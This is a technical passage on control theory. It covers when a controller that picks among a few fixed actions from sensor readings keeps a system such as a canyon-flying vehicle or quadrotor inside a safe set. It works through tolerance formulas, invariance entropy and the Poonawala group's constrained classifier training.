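No other rule that uses only the current reading can tolerate a larger sensor error. When the reading is at the point where such a rule switches actions, the true state may lie up to $\varepsilon$ to either side, so both actions must be allowed throughout that interval.

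At $a = 1.5$ with pushes of ±0.5, the tolerance is 1/3. For example, if the state is −1/3 and the sensor reads zero, the controller pushes the wrong way and the state moves to exactly −1, which is still in $S$. Stronger pushes reduce the tolerance, which falls to 0.13 at $c = 0.8$. At $a = 2$ the tolerance is zero, and above 2 no pair of pushes $\pm c$ works even with a perfect sensor.

The choice $c = a - 1$ leaves no reserve at the edge, because a state at 1 returns to exactly 1. If a disturbance of up to $\delta$ also acts on the system in each period, the push must be at least $a - 1 + \delta$, and the tolerance falls to

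$$\frac{2 - a - 2\delta}{a}.$$

The disturbance reduces the tolerance both by requiring a stronger push at the edge and by leaving less room for a wrong push in the middle. With $a = 1.5$, raising $\delta$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the tolerance from 0.33 to 0.2.

With $M$ actions and no disturbance, each action $u$ is allowed on an interval of length $2/a$ centred at $-u/a$. The two outermost intervals must reach the ends of $S$, which puts their centres at $\pm(1 - 1/a)$. If the others are evenly spaced between them, neighbouring centres are

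$$\frac{2(a-1)}{a(M-1)}$$

apart. Neighbouring intervals overlap by $2/a$ minus this distance. The tolerance is half the overlap:

$$\varepsilon_M = \frac{1}{a} - \frac{a-1}{a(M-1)} = \frac{M-a}{a(M-1)}.$$

| Number of actions | Tolerance at $a = 1.5$ | Tolerance at $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 0.67 | 0.50 |

However many actions are available, the sensor error $\varepsilon$ that can be tolerated is at most $1/a$. The sensor locates the state only to within an interval of length $2\varepsilon$, which grows to $2a\varepsilon$ under any single action and must then fit into $S$, which has length 2. Adding a third action to two halves the gap between the tolerable error and this limit, and each further action adds less than the one before.

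### When the allowed sets leave gaps

If the sets $S_b$ do not cover $S$, some state has no allowed action and no classifier can make $S$ invariant. An engineer can remove such states, but then actions that lead into the removed region are no longer allowed, and more states may have to be removed. In the scalar example with $a = 1.5$ and pushes of only ±0.4, no action is allowed beyond $|x| = 0.933$. Removing those states lowers the bound to 0.889, and the next round lowers it to 0.859. Further rounds bring the bound closer to 0.8 but never reach it.

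Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Infinite Horizon Safety Controller Synthesis through Disjunctive Polyhedral Abstract Interpretation*, handle this with a technique from program analysis. Their algorithm computes which states to remove, and deliberately removes too many so that the process ends. The remaining set is smaller than necessary but still control invariant. The controller looks up which actions are forbidden in the current state and picks any other action. One of their examples is a voltage converter with two switch settings, which must keep its output within 10% of 3.3 volts and makes a decision every 0.02 milliseconds. They represent sensor error as a disturbance that the controller must withstand in every period.

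A finite list of actions causes another difficulty. Control invariance allows a different input in every state, and a set can be control invariant even though no finite list of actions keeps the system inside. Rungger and Zamani (2017), in *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems*, give the example

$$x^+ = x + u + w, \qquad |w| \le 1, \qquad S = [-1, 1].$$

The disturbance $w$ can shift the state by up to 1 in either direction, so to keep the state in $[-1, 1]$ the controller must first bring it to exactly zero, with $u = -x$. Every state therefore needs its own action. Enlarging the set slightly to $S = [-1.1, 1.1]$ makes eleven actions spaced 0.2 apart enough, because each one works for all states within 0.1 of the state it was designed for.

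Rungger and Zamani prove a general version of this. Finitely many actions suffice if $S$ is closed and bounded, each action's effect varies continuously with the state, and every state has an action that moves it strictly inside $S$ under every disturbance. This is because an action that moves one state strictly inside $S$ does the same for all states in a small neighbourhood of it, and finitely many such neighbourhoods cover $S$.

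### Different states with the same reading

A measurement classifier $C_Y$ without memory cannot distinguish states that produce the same reading, so it can make $S$ invariant only if those states share an allowed action:

$$\bigcap_{x \in S,\ H(x) = y} A(x) \ne \varnothing \quad \text{for every reading } y \text{ that occurs in } S.$$

The condition is also sufficient, because the classifier can label each reading with an action shared by all the states that produce it. If the condition fails for a reading, every label is wrong for at least one of those states.

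A simpler sensor for the canyon vehicle, which reports only the heading, barely satisfies the condition. At any heading other than zero, a vehicle close enough to an edge would leave $S$ by flying forward, so the only labels safe at every offset are turns. The resulting classifier is safe but almost never selects forward flight.

A sensor that reports only the offset $d$ is generally not enough to keep the vehicle in $S$. At $d = 0.48$ m, a vehicle with a heading of 90 degrees must turn right and one with a heading of −90 degrees must not, but the sensor gives the same reading for both. Turning does not change $d$, so once the label is a turn, the reading stays the same and the vehicle keeps turning until it leaves $S$. If the label is "forward", a vehicle with a nonzero heading drifts sideways. In a straight canyon, such a classifier can keep a vehicle in $S$ only if its heading is exactly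 zero.

Memory can help here because it lets the controller infer its heading. A controller that starts with $|d| \le 0.45$ m can safely fly forward for one period, infer the heading from the change in offset, $0.05\sin\psi$, and then track the heading from its own commands. Memory brings no such advantage when the controller knows the state exactly. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010) restates the known result that such a controller can be as permissive as safety allows while using only the current state.

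A controller that makes full use of memory tracks the set of all states consistent with every reading so far. A system with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ such sets, so this method quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows. *Efficient Safety Control Synthesis with Imperfect State Information* (Yang and Ozay, 2020) proposes a method for noisy state estimates that needs less computation. It searches for a set $C$ inside the safe set such that, for every estimate that a state in $C$ can produce, a single input moves all states consistent with that estimate into $C$. The controller then needs only the latest estimate.

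This condition is stricter than necessary because the consistent states include some outside $C$, where the system never goes. In the scalar example with two actions, the exact condition allows an error of $(2-a)/a$, but this one allows only a third as much, because the push must also bring back states up to $2\varepsilon$ beyond the edge. Yang and Ozay give a six-state example in which their method finds no safe starting state and the full treatment finds three. The example has only one input, so there is no control choice to make and the difference comes entirely from the method of proof.

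They also applied the method to a small aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with a camera under its belly that finds the centreline. The model has four state variables, and the aircraft must stay within 1 metre of the line. The proof assumes that the camera's estimates are accurate to 2 centimetres in offset and 0.4 degrees in heading, and that the other two variables are known exactly. In a flight simulator, the aircraft stayed within its limits, but the errors sometimes exceeded the assumed bounds near the centreline, where the landing gear hides part of the markings. Yang and Ozay argue that this is unlikely to matter, because the system tolerates larger errors in the middle of the set. The scalar example supports the general idea that tolerance depends on the state, but their proof uses a single fixed error bound, so it does not cover these runs. Their framework also permits a bound that varies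 with the state, which could cover them.

### How few actions can suffice

A classifier with three labels reduces the canyon vehicle's 200 range readings to at most 1.6 bits per decision. The limit on such a reduction depends on how fast the system's trajectories spread apart. In 2009, Colonius and Kawan introduced invariance entropy, a measure of this limit for continuous-time systems.

A **spanning set** for duration $T$ is a finite collection of control signals such that, for every starting state in $S$, at least one of them keeps the system in $S$ for the whole time $T$. The signals are fixed in advance but may vary over time, so a classifier's constant actions are a special case. Let $r(T)$ be the smallest number of signals in a spanning set. The invariance entropy is its exponential growth rate:

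$$h = \limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \log r(T).$$

This long-term rate also limits what is possible in a single period. Playing $k$ signals of length $T$ one after another gives a signal of length $kT$, so $r(kT) \le r(T)^k$. Taking logarithms, dividing by $kT$ and letting $k$ grow gives

$$r(T) \ge e^{hT}.$$

A classifier that decides every $T$ seconds therefore needs at least $e^{hT}$ actions to keep the system in $S$, however it was trained. *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization* uses this bound as the theoretical minimum number of actions for its learned controllers.

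In the scalar example, suppose the deviation grows at rate $\lambda$ in continuous time, so that $a = e^{\lambda T}$. Two states that receive the same action end up $a$ times as far apart. All states that share an action must therefore start in an interval of length $2/a$, and covering $[-1, 1]$ takes at least $a$ such intervals. This gives $h = \lambda$ and agrees with the tolerance formula, which gives a negative tolerance when $M$ is smaller than $a$. If the deviation doubles every second, a controller that decides once a second needs at least two actions, and one that decides every five seconds needs at least 32.

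The canyon vehicle's entropy in a straight canyon is zero because two signals, "right, left, right, left" and "left, right, left, right", are enough for any length of time. The bound then requires only one action, but the vehicle needs two, since only a right turn is safe at one corner of $S$ and only a left turn is safe at the opposite corner. Entropy measures long-run growth in the number of signals needed, so the true minimum number of actions can be higher than the bound when decision periods are short.

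Invariance entropy assumes that the future follows exactly from the starting state and the signal. Disturbances break this assumption, because a signal fixed in advance cannot respond to them. Rungger and Zamani therefore count regions instead of signals: each region comes with one action that takes all its states back into $S$, whatever the disturbance does. One of their examples is

$$x^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}x + u + w, \qquad |u| \le 1, \quad |w| \le 3, \quad S = [-4, 4].$$

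The controller needs one bit of information about the state per decision, although earlier theories suggested that it needs none because deviations halve in each period. The actions $u = 1$ and $u = -1$ work on $[-4, 0]$ and $[0, 4]$ respectively. These intervals share only the point zero, so this controller tolerates no sensing error. For the earlier scalar example with a disturbance of up to $\delta$, the general lower bound implies that a classifier needs at least $a/(1-\delta)$ actions.

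A system can also require a lot of information without instability or disturbances. In the preprint *Invariance Entropy in the Dust*, Yao (2026) constructs a system whose state contains an infinite sequence of binary instructions. To stay exactly in the set, the control must follow one new instruction in each unit of time, so the number of signals needed doubles each time. But a mistake has exponentially less effect the later it occurs, so if the system may stray from the set by a small fixed distance, only the first few instructions matter, and a fixed number of signals is enough forever. The high information requirement comes entirely from demanding exact invariance of a very thin set. The canyon doesn't require such precision, because $S$ has room to spare.

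### Grids and the price of few actions

The most direct way to find the sets $S_b$ is to cut the state space into a grid. For each cell and action, a program computes an outer estimate of where the cell's states can go. It then repeatedly removes cells that have no safe action, until there are none left to remove. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

*Guaranteed memory reduction in synthesis of correct-by-design invariance controllers* (Macoveiciuc and Reissig, 2020) applies a grid to a disturbed pendulum near its upright position. The grid divides each of the two state variables into 256 intervals, giving 65,536 cells, and the controller chooses among 19 inputs. The standard version of the algorithm stores every possible transition between cells and used 500 megabytes of memory. The new version recomputes transitions when it needs them, and it used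 20 megabytes and ran in four seconds. Its memory use still grows in proportion to the number of cells, and four state variables at the same resolution would give 4.3 billion cells.

A coarser grid has fewer cells, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization* tests a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables. Dividing each variable into two intervals gives 4,096 cells, and dividing each into five gives 244 million, of which 2.2 million touch the safe set. The coarse grid, with actions chosen by a neural network, kept the quadrotor in the safe set in 99.975% of runs. The fine grid, with a standard linear controller, did so in only 77%, so a finer grid does not make up for poorly matched actions. A partition learned together with its actions achieved a result similar to the coarse grid's with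 26 regions.

The same paper argues that using fewer actions can make sensing easier, because the sensor has fewer cases to tell apart. In the scalar example with $a = 2$, however, using fewer actions requires more accurate sensing. A controller with two actions has only one boundary to recognise but must locate it without any error, while a controller with five actions has four boundaries and tolerates an error of 0.38 at each. Using few actions therefore does not guarantee that a cheap camera will be accurate enough.

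Deciding more often can help more than adding actions. If the deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 per period, halving the period reduces that factor to 1.22 and raises the tolerance with two actions from 0.33 to 0.63. With the original period, even an unlimited number of actions would raise the tolerance only to 0.67.

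## Training a classifier under invariance constraints

An engineer who knows which actions keep the canyon vehicle in $S$ still has to decide where to switch between them. Labelled examples can guide that decision, because they record what a person would do in a few states. The 2021 method of Poonawala and colleagues searches for switching surfaces that classify the examples correctly and make $S$ invariant. It assumes the controller can switch at any moment, so invariance depends on the velocities at the boundary of $S$, as in Nagumo's condition.

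### Regions and enclosures

The state classifier $C_X$ consists of a few hyperplanes, which are straight lines when the state has two variables. Hyperplane $i$ contains the states where $w_i \cdot x + w_{i0} = 0$. Training adjusts the coefficients $w_i$ and $w_{i0}$, and $W$ stands for all of them together. The hyperplanes cut the state space into flat-sided regions with one label each:

$$X_j = \{x : E_j(W)\,x + e_j(W) \ge 0\}.$$

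The entries of $E_j$ and $e_j$ are coefficients from $W$, each with a plus or minus sign, so they change linearly as the hyperplanes move. The canyon vehicle needs two lines. It turns right beyond one, turns left beyond the other and flies forward between them.

The method also needs the velocity in each region, and the exact formula is often nonlinear. In a bend with curvature $\rho$ (one divided by the radius), forward flight at $v = 0.5$ m/s gives

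$$\dot{\psi} = \frac{v\rho\cos\psi}{1+\rho d}, \qquad \dot{d} = v\sin\psi.$$

The curvature changes along the canyon, so the same heading and offset can go with different velocities. Poonawala and colleagues therefore work with an **affine differential inclusion**, a set of possible velocities built from several affine functions of the state:

$$\dot{x} \in \mathrm{co}\{A_1x + a_1,\ \ldots,\ A_mx + a_m\}.$$

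Here $\mathrm{co}$ is the convex hull. If this set contains the real velocity in every state, a proof that covers the whole set also covers the real vehicle. But a loose enclosure contains velocities that the vehicle never has, and if one of them points out of $S$, the proof fails even if the classifier is safe.

For forward flight they use two affine functions, which together permit

$$\dot{d} = v\psi, \qquad |\dot{\psi}| \le v\alpha,$$

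where the number $\alpha$ is meant to bound the effect of the curvature. Each turn on the spot has a constant velocity and needs only one function.

A classifier trained on sensor data will not switch actions exactly on the designed hyperplanes, so the method replaces each hyperplane with two copies, one shifted by $\Delta$ to each side. In the margin band between them, it allows the velocities of both neighbouring actions and all weighted averages of the two, including those that slide along the switching surface.

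The safe set enters through the function $V$ and its known vectors $p_i$, one for each edge. The proof has to check each piece of the boundary, meaning the part of one edge that lies in one region or band. On each piece, every affine function $k$ in the enclosure must satisfy

$$p_i \cdot (A_kx + a_k) \le 0.$$

The pieces include their endpoints, so the method also tests every velocity at a corner against both edges. Alyaseen and colleagues used a wedge to show that this is necessary.

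### The duality lemma

Each piece of an edge contains infinitely many states, so a computer cannot check the inequality at every one. Poonawala and colleagues use a lemma that reduces the check to finding a few non-negative numbers. Suppose the set $\{x : Gx + g \ge 0\}$ is not empty. Then the statement

$$Gx + g \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; r \cdot x + q \le 0$$

is true if and only if there is a vector $\nu \ge 0$ with

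$$G^{\mathsf T}\nu + r = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad g \cdot \nu + q \le 0.$$

The entries of $\nu$ are called multipliers. To see why they are sufficient, substitute $r = -G^{\mathsf T}\nu$:

$$r \cdot x + q = -\nu \cdot (Gx + g) + (g \cdot \nu + q).$$

On the set, the first term is at most zero because $\nu$ and $Gx + g$ are both non-negative, and the second is at most zero by assumption. The converse, that multipliers exist whenever the implication is true, follows from the theory of linear inequalities. For the invariance test, $r = A_k^{\mathsf T}p_i$ and $q = a_k \cdot p_i$.

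The canyon's edge at $d = 0.5$ shows the lemma at work. Suppose the vehicle switches from "forward" to "turn right" on the line $\psi + kd = c$, where $k$ sets the tilt of the line. With the margin band, it may still fly forward up to $\psi + kd = c + \Delta$. On this edge $p = (0, 2)$, and the modelled forward flight has $\dot{d} = 0.5\psi$, so the condition is simply $\psi \le 0$. The edge and the band supply the inequalities

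$$c + \Delta - \psi - kd \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad d - 0.5 \ge 0.$$

With multiplier 1 for the band and $k$ for the edge,

$$\psi = (c + \Delta - 0.5k) - 1\cdot(c + \Delta - \psi - kd) - k\cdot(d - 0.5).$$

The last two terms cannot be positive on this piece, so the multipliers prove the condition if $c + \Delta - 0.5k \le 0$. This gives

$$k \ge 2(c + \Delta).$$

One inequality between the classifier's coefficients now covers every state on that piece of the edge.

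The 2019 paper by Poonawala and colleagues used a weaker version of the lemma. Multipliers of the required form proved the condition, but the condition could also hold when no such multipliers existed. The 2021 lemma makes the two equivalent, so if no multipliers exist for a given classifier, some velocity in the enclosure points out of $S$.

### The optimization problem

The full training problem combines the examples with these conditions:

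$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{W,\,\nu}\quad & \sum_i \|w_i\| \\
\text{subject to}\quad & E_j(W)\,x^s + e_j(W) \ge 1 && \text{for each labelled state } x^s \text{ and its region } j, \\
& G^{\mathsf T}\nu + A_k^{\mathsf T}p_i = 0 && \text{for each piece and each velocity}, \\
& g \cdot \nu + a_k \cdot p_i \le 0, \quad \nu \ge 0 && \text{for each piece and each velocity}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Each piece has its own $G$ and $g$, and each combination of piece and velocity has its own multipliers.

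The objective and the data constraints come from the support vector machine, a standard method for training classifiers. The data constraints put every example on the correct side of each hyperplane, at a distance of at least $1/\|w_i\|$. Making $\|w_i\|$ small therefore keeps the hyperplanes far from the examples. The other constraints are the invariance conditions. If $W$ and $\nu$ satisfy them, $S$ is guaranteed to be invariant for the modelled system, even if the objective has not reached its minimum.

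For the canyon vehicle, the proof is short. Two parallel lines and their bands divide the state space into five parts. With a moderate tilt, all five meet each of the edges at $d = \pm 0.5$, but only one turning region meets each heading edge. If the two affine functions for forward flight are counted separately, there are 22 combinations of piece and velocity, each with a few multipliers.

The difficulty is that $G$ and $g$ contain the classifier's coefficients, and the constraints multiply them by $\nu$. A problem of this kind is bilinear, meaning linear in either group of variables while the other stays fixed. In the worked example, if the coefficient of $\psi$ is a variable $w_\psi$ instead of 1, one of the constraints becomes

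$$w_\psi\,\nu_1 = 1.$$

The pairs $(0.5,\, 2)$ and $(2,\, 0.5)$ both satisfy it, but their midpoint $(1.25,\, 1.25)$ has a product of 1.56, so the feasible set is not convex. Methods that rely on convexity therefore aren't guaranteed to find the best solution, or any solution. Bilinear problems are typically NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

### The solver

Poonawala and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which repeats two steps. The first moves $W$ a short way in the direction that most reduces the training loss, ignoring the invariance constraints. The second, called projection, looks for the nearest $W$ that satisfies them. Projection is routine when the feasible set is convex, but here it is itself a bilinear problem.

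They look for a solution by alternate convex search. The constraints are linear in the multipliers when $W$ is fixed and linear in $W$ when the multipliers are fixed, so a standard solver can find the best value of either one given the other. The search alternates between the two until $W$ barely changes.

The 2019 paper by Poonawala and colleagues gives the details for a closely related problem. It adds slack variables, which measure how much the constraints are violated, so that both halves of the search always have a solution. The solver minimizes the total slack plus $\beta$ times the distance that $W$ has moved. In their experiment $\beta$ was 0.001, which gave removing slack far more weight than staying close to the starting point. The solution is a proof only if the slack reaches zero.

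As long as the list of constraints stays the same, neither half of the search can make the objective worse, but the search can get stuck. For example, suppose the constraint is $w_\psi\nu_1 = 1$ and the search starts at $w_\psi = 0$. Every choice of $\nu_1$ then leaves a slack of 1, so the solver may return $\nu_1 = 0$. Every choice of $w_\psi$ now also leaves a slack of 1, so the search stops, even though $w_\psi = \nu_1 = 1$ satisfies the constraint exactly. Poonawala and colleagues call the search a heuristic and say it may not converge.

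The list of constraints can also change during the search, because a hyperplane that moves may start to cross an edge of $S$, which creates new pieces to check. According to the 2019 paper, using the same partition for the dynamics and for $V$ avoids this.

A safe classifier may therefore exist even if the search fails to find one. If the search succeeds, anyone can easily verify the result by substituting the numbers into the constraints, without running the solver. In a review of the paper on his laboratory's website, Poonawala wrote that bilinear problems are "often unreliable to solve" and that it was unclear whether the optimization would succeed on other problems.

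### Tilted switching surfaces in the canyon

The canyon problem is small enough to solve by hand. The numbers that follow are an original calculation, not published results.

Suppose the vehicle turns right when $\psi + kd > c$, turns left when $\psi + kd < -c$, and flies forward otherwise. The three labelled examples are the same as for the data-only classifier, so $c$ is again $\pi/12$, or 15 degrees. Every example has $d = 0$, so the data constraints hold for any $k$, and only the invariance conditions determine how far the decision surfaces must tilt.

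Without a margin band, the condition from the worked example is $k \ge 2c = 0.52$. With $\Delta = 0.05$, measured in radians of heading, it becomes $k \ge 0.62$. There is also an upper limit. At the corner where the heading is 90 degrees and $d = -0.5$, forward flight in a bend could increase the heading in the model, so the vehicle has to turn right. That requires

$$\pi/2 - 0.5k \ge c + \Delta,$$

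or $k \le 2.52$.

| Tilt $k$ | Largest heading for forward flight at $d = 0.5$ m, including the band | Invariance proof | Final offset in a straight canyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (data only) | 18° | Fails | Leaves $S$ |
| 0.52 | 3° | Only without the band | 0.50 m |
| 0.62 | 0° | Succeeds | 0.42 m |
| 1.0 | −11° | Succeeds | 0.26 m |
| 2.5 | −54° | Succeeds | 0.10 m |

The final offsets come from following the closed loop. Take $k = 0.62$ and the vehicle that left $S$ under the data-only classifier, starting on the centre line with a heading of 60 degrees. It again turns right to 15 degrees and starts to fly forward, but moving outward now raises $\psi + kd$ above $c$, so the vehicle has to turn right a little more. It slides along the line $\psi = c - kd$, and its heading shrinks as its offset grows. The heading reaches zero at

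$$d = c/k \approx 0.42 \text{ m},$$

which the vehicle approaches ever more slowly. From then on it flies parallel to the path, 8 centimetres inside the edge of $S$.

A vehicle that starts at $d = 0.5$ m turns until it points slightly inward, then crosses to the other side of the canyon and settles near −0.42 m. With this tilt, the vehicle generally does not return to the centre, and invariance does not require it to. A larger $k$ makes the vehicle settle closer to the centre line, but the objective favours the smallest permissible tilt because tilting a surface increases $\|w_i\|$. Training therefore tends to return a classifier that only just passes the invariance test.

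The classifier with $k = 0.62$ still passes two of the more demanding earlier tests. Just outside $d = 0.5$ it permits forward flight only at negative headings, so $V$ doesn't rise there and the layer condition holds. It is also safe in a straight canyon if it decides every 0.1 seconds. Even at the outer limit of the band, the vehicle flies forward only when $\psi \le k(0.5 - d)$, and one period of forward flight then uses up at most 3% of the remaining distance to the edge.

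### Errors in the printed model

The December 2020 preprint of the 2021 paper contains several errors in the canyon model, which the journal version may have corrected. Most of the errors don't affect the canyon result, but someone who applied the formulas to a different safe set could get an invalid proof.

For forward flight in a bend, the preprint computes the bound on heading drift as

$$\alpha = \max\left|\frac{\rho_{\max}\cos\psi_{\max}}{1 \pm \rho_{\max}d_{\max}}\right|.$$

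The cosine is largest at $\psi = 0$, so a correct bound has 1 in place of $\cos\psi_{\max}$. The sharpest bend in the model has a radius of 5 metres ($\rho_{\max} = 0.2$), which gives a maximum drift of 0.11 rad/s. To cover $S$, $\psi_{\max}$ has to be close to 90 degrees, where the printed formula gives almost no drift, so the enclosure leaves out most of the velocities that the vehicle has in a bend.

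The preprint also replaces $\sin\psi$ with $\psi$ without allowing for the difference. At a heading of 90 degrees, the modelled sideways speed is 0.79 m/s, while the true speed is 0.5 m/s. The model permits only the value $v\psi$, so it excludes the true sideways velocity at every heading except zero.

Neither error affects the conclusion for the canyon rectangle, because each of its edges limits only one variable. Only the sign of $\dot{d}$ matters on the edges at $d = \pm 0.5$, and $\sin\psi$ and $\psi$ have the same sign. On the heading edges, the classifier turns the vehicle inward, so drift during forward flight is irrelevant. The drift error can matter on a slanted edge. Suppose $S$ had the edge $\psi + d = 0.4$, and the vehicle were on it at $\psi = -0.1$ and $d = 0.5$. Forward flight reduces $d$ at 0.05 m/s, so the vehicle appears to move inward if the modelled drift is close to zero.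 In a bend of radius 5 metres, however, the heading can increase at 0.09 rad/s, so $\psi + d$ increases and the vehicle leaves $S$.

For headings up to 90 degrees in either direction, $\sin\psi$ lies between $(2/\pi)\psi$ and $\psi$, so four affine functions are enough for a correct enclosure. They combine each of these two slopes with the largest drift in each direction. The canyon conditions $k \ge 0.52$ and $k \ge 0.62$ stay the same.

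A sign error in equation 38 is more serious. The constraints need the two inequalities $p_i \cdot x - 1 \ge 0$ and $-p_i \cdot x + 1 \ge 0$ to restrict the test to an edge, where $p_i \cdot x = 1$, but the preprint has −1 in both. No state satisfies both printed inequalities, so each piece of the boundary is empty and the lemma no longer applies. Suitable multipliers then exist for every $W$, because adding the two inequalities gives $-2 \ge 0$, and a large enough multiple of this makes $g \cdot \nu + a_k \cdot p_i$ as negative as necessary. A program using the printed equation would accept any classifier, including the data-only one, which lets the system leave $S$. The classifier that Poonawala and colleagues trained with the constraints behaved differently from the data-only one, so their program probably used the correct sign.

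In the printed model of turning, the rotation rate appears in the equation for $d$ instead of the equation for $\psi$. As printed, the model would let a left turn at a heading of 90 degrees pass the test, even though the turn takes the vehicle straight out of $S$. This is most likely a writing error, since the 2019 paper gives both equations correctly.

Finally, the preprint adds $\Delta$ to $w_{i0}$ without fixing the length of $w_i$, so $\Delta$ isn't a distance. Multiplying all the coefficients of a hyperplane by ten makes its band ten times narrower. With the scaling that the data constraints produce in the canyon, $\Delta = 0.05$ corresponds to a heading error of 0.013 radians, or less than one degree, instead of 0.05. The required tilt is then only 0.55, and the vehicle settles at 0.48 m. Anyone who wants the proof to cover a particular sensing error has to convert that error into the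 scale of the trained coefficients.

### Two simulated experiments

In 2019, Poonawala and colleagues tested whether constraints can compensate for a wrong label. They simulated a quadrotor flying through a canyon with a laser scanner that returned 420 readings. They fitted an approximate sensor map to scans from nine states, which combined headings of −30, 0 and 30 degrees with offsets $d$ of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 metres. Normally, the three scans from the centre line would have served as labelled examples. For this test, they assigned the label "forward" to the scan from $d = 0.5$ m at a heading of 30 degrees, where the vehicle is at the side and points further outward.

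They trained one classifier on these examples alone. For the other, they added constraints that made two chosen states locally asymptotically stable, meaning the vehicle returns to either state after a small disturbance from it. Both states had a heading of zero, one on each side of the centre line, and the constraints applied to bends with a radius of 1 metre.

Without the constraints, some flights drifted to the side and crashed. In the others, the vehicle reached a surface between "turn left" and "turn right" and switched back and forth there without moving along the canyon. With the constraints, the flights reached the line of equilibria between the two chosen states.

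The constrained classifier had an advantage because the team gave it correct information about where the vehicle should settle, which the other classifier lacked. The constraints concerned stability near two points, so the experiment didn't test whether the vehicle stays in a given safe set. The conditions also relied on a linear approximation of the sensor map, and the paper gives no bound on the approximation error.

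The same wrong label would leave the 2021 training problem with no solution. That problem requires every example to be classified as labeled, and an example labeled "forward" at $d = 0.5$ with a positive heading contradicts the invariance condition. The 2019 training only penalized misclassified examples, so it could satisfy the constraints by misclassifying the faulty one. With the 2021 method, the engineer at least learns that there is a conflict, but then has to find the example that caused it.

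The 2019 paper also describes a classifier trained on correct labels without constraints. In a straight canyon, its flights settled at zero heading within a limited range of offsets, much as in the calculation for tilted surfaces. Its surfaces could tilt without an explicit constraint because it worked directly on scans, which change with both offset and heading. The 2021 data-only classifier was trained on states, so it lacked the cue that scans provide.

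For the 2021 experiment, Poonawala and colleagues built a straight canyon, 5 metres deep, that widened from 1 metre at the bottom to 5 metres at the top. They trained one state classifier with the invariance constraints, using $\Delta = 0.05$ and $\rho_{\max} = 0.2$, and one without. To convert both into classifiers of laser scans, they recorded 180 scans at known states drawn from a unit square. The square has less than a third of the area of the safe set $S$, so they recorded no scans in large parts of it.

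The plotted flight with the constraints stayed inside $S$, unlike the data-only flight, and made progress along the canyon. Poonawala and colleagues write that using the constraints "appears to render" the set invariant. The caution is appropriate because a simulation covers only the starting states used in its runs, and the preprint does not give the number of runs. The proof also concerned the state classifier, while the vehicle flew with a scan classifier whose switching errors they did not measure. Finally, the vehicle in the model reaches each commanded speed at once, but the simulated quadrotor had inertia, at least in the 2019 version, where lower-level controllers tracked the commanded speeds.

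Poonawala's review notes that the paper contains only one example. The review also calls two of the method's requirements "impractical": a known model of the state's dynamics and sensor data recorded at known states.

### Later work on piecewise affine systems

Poonawala's group has since developed faster ways to find invariant sets for systems whose velocity does not jump. *Invariant Set Estimation for Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems* (Samanipour and Poonawala, 2024) considers systems that follow a different affine law in each cell of a partition, with the laws agreeing at the borders. Neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and return positive inputs unchanged, compute functions of this kind.

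The 2021 method starts with a safe set and searches for the switching surfaces. The 2024 method starts with the partition and searches for an invariant set $\{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$, where $h$ is also affine in each cell. It requires

$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

throughout the domain, where $\alpha$ is now a positive constant that limits how fast $h$ may fall. In each cell both sides are affine, so the inequality holds everywhere in the cell if it holds at the corners. With $\alpha$ fixed, this gives a linear program, which solvers handle reliably, and no multipliers are necessary. If the program finds no valid $h$, the algorithm splits the troublesome cells and tries again.

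This shortcut depends on knowing where the cells are. When training moves the hyperplanes, the corners of the cells move too, and their coordinates are nonlinear functions of $W$. The 2021 constraints avoid computing the corners, but they require multiplying $W$ by $\nu$.

For an inverted pendulum, modelled by a ReLU network with eight neurons in its hidden layer, the program began with 34 cells, ended with 680 and took about 10 seconds. For a system with four state variables, the number of cells grew from 192 to 17,689 and the program took 48 minutes. The number of cells is therefore still an obstacle when the state has many variables.

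The 2024 result does not cover systems with a classifier in the loop. Samanipour and Poonawala state that their argument fails if the dynamics involve switching, because the velocity then differs between the two sides of a border. However, if the classifier's hyperplanes and the set $S$ are both fixed, the 2021 constraints are linear in the multipliers. Checking a given state classifier is then also a linear program, and only the search for new surfaces is bilinear.

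The 2024 proof applies to the learned network, which may differ from the real pendulum. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (Samanipour and Poonawala, 2026) added a check against the original nonlinear equations. The algorithm first finds invariant sets for a ReLU model using several values of $\alpha$ and takes their union, which is also invariant. *Replacing K-infinity Function with Leaky ReLU in Barrier Function Design* (2025) had introduced this union, and *SEROAISE* (2025) used related conditions to estimate the states from which a system converges to an equilibrium.

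The algorithm then examines each flat piece of the union's boundary. Using Farkas' lemma, which is closely related to the 2021 duality lemma, it searches for a state where no permissible input prevents the real system from leaving the union. If it finds one, it enlarges the modelled uncertainty in that cell and solves the linear programs again. The procedure took 46 seconds for the pendulum and 24 minutes for a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables.

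This check, which Samanipour and Poonawala call exact, is exact only if it finds the worst state on each piece. Finding that state is a nonlinear problem, and the general-purpose solvers they suggest can stop at a local minimum and miss a violation. Passing the check also shows only that some input from a continuous range keeps the state in the set. A filter that knows the state can select that input, but that input may not be one of a classifier's three fixed actions.

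## Learning the regions and the actions together

The canyon vehicle had three fixed actions, and training only decided where to switch between them. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, it is hard to know in advance which short list of thrusts and torques is enough to keep it safe, and the best regions depend on that list. In *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization*, Yuceel, Tchalakov and Mitra (2026) train a network to choose the actions and the regions together.

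The simulated quadrotor's state consists of its position, velocity, three orientation angles and three rotation rates. The controller sets its thrust and three torques. The safe set $S = \{x : V(x) \le \rho\}$, with $\rho = 5$, surrounds hover at a fixed point. Every 0.02 seconds the controller reads the state and picks one signal from a finite codebook. Each signal consists of two constant inputs, applied for 0.01 seconds each with no measurement in between.

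### Regions from nearest codes

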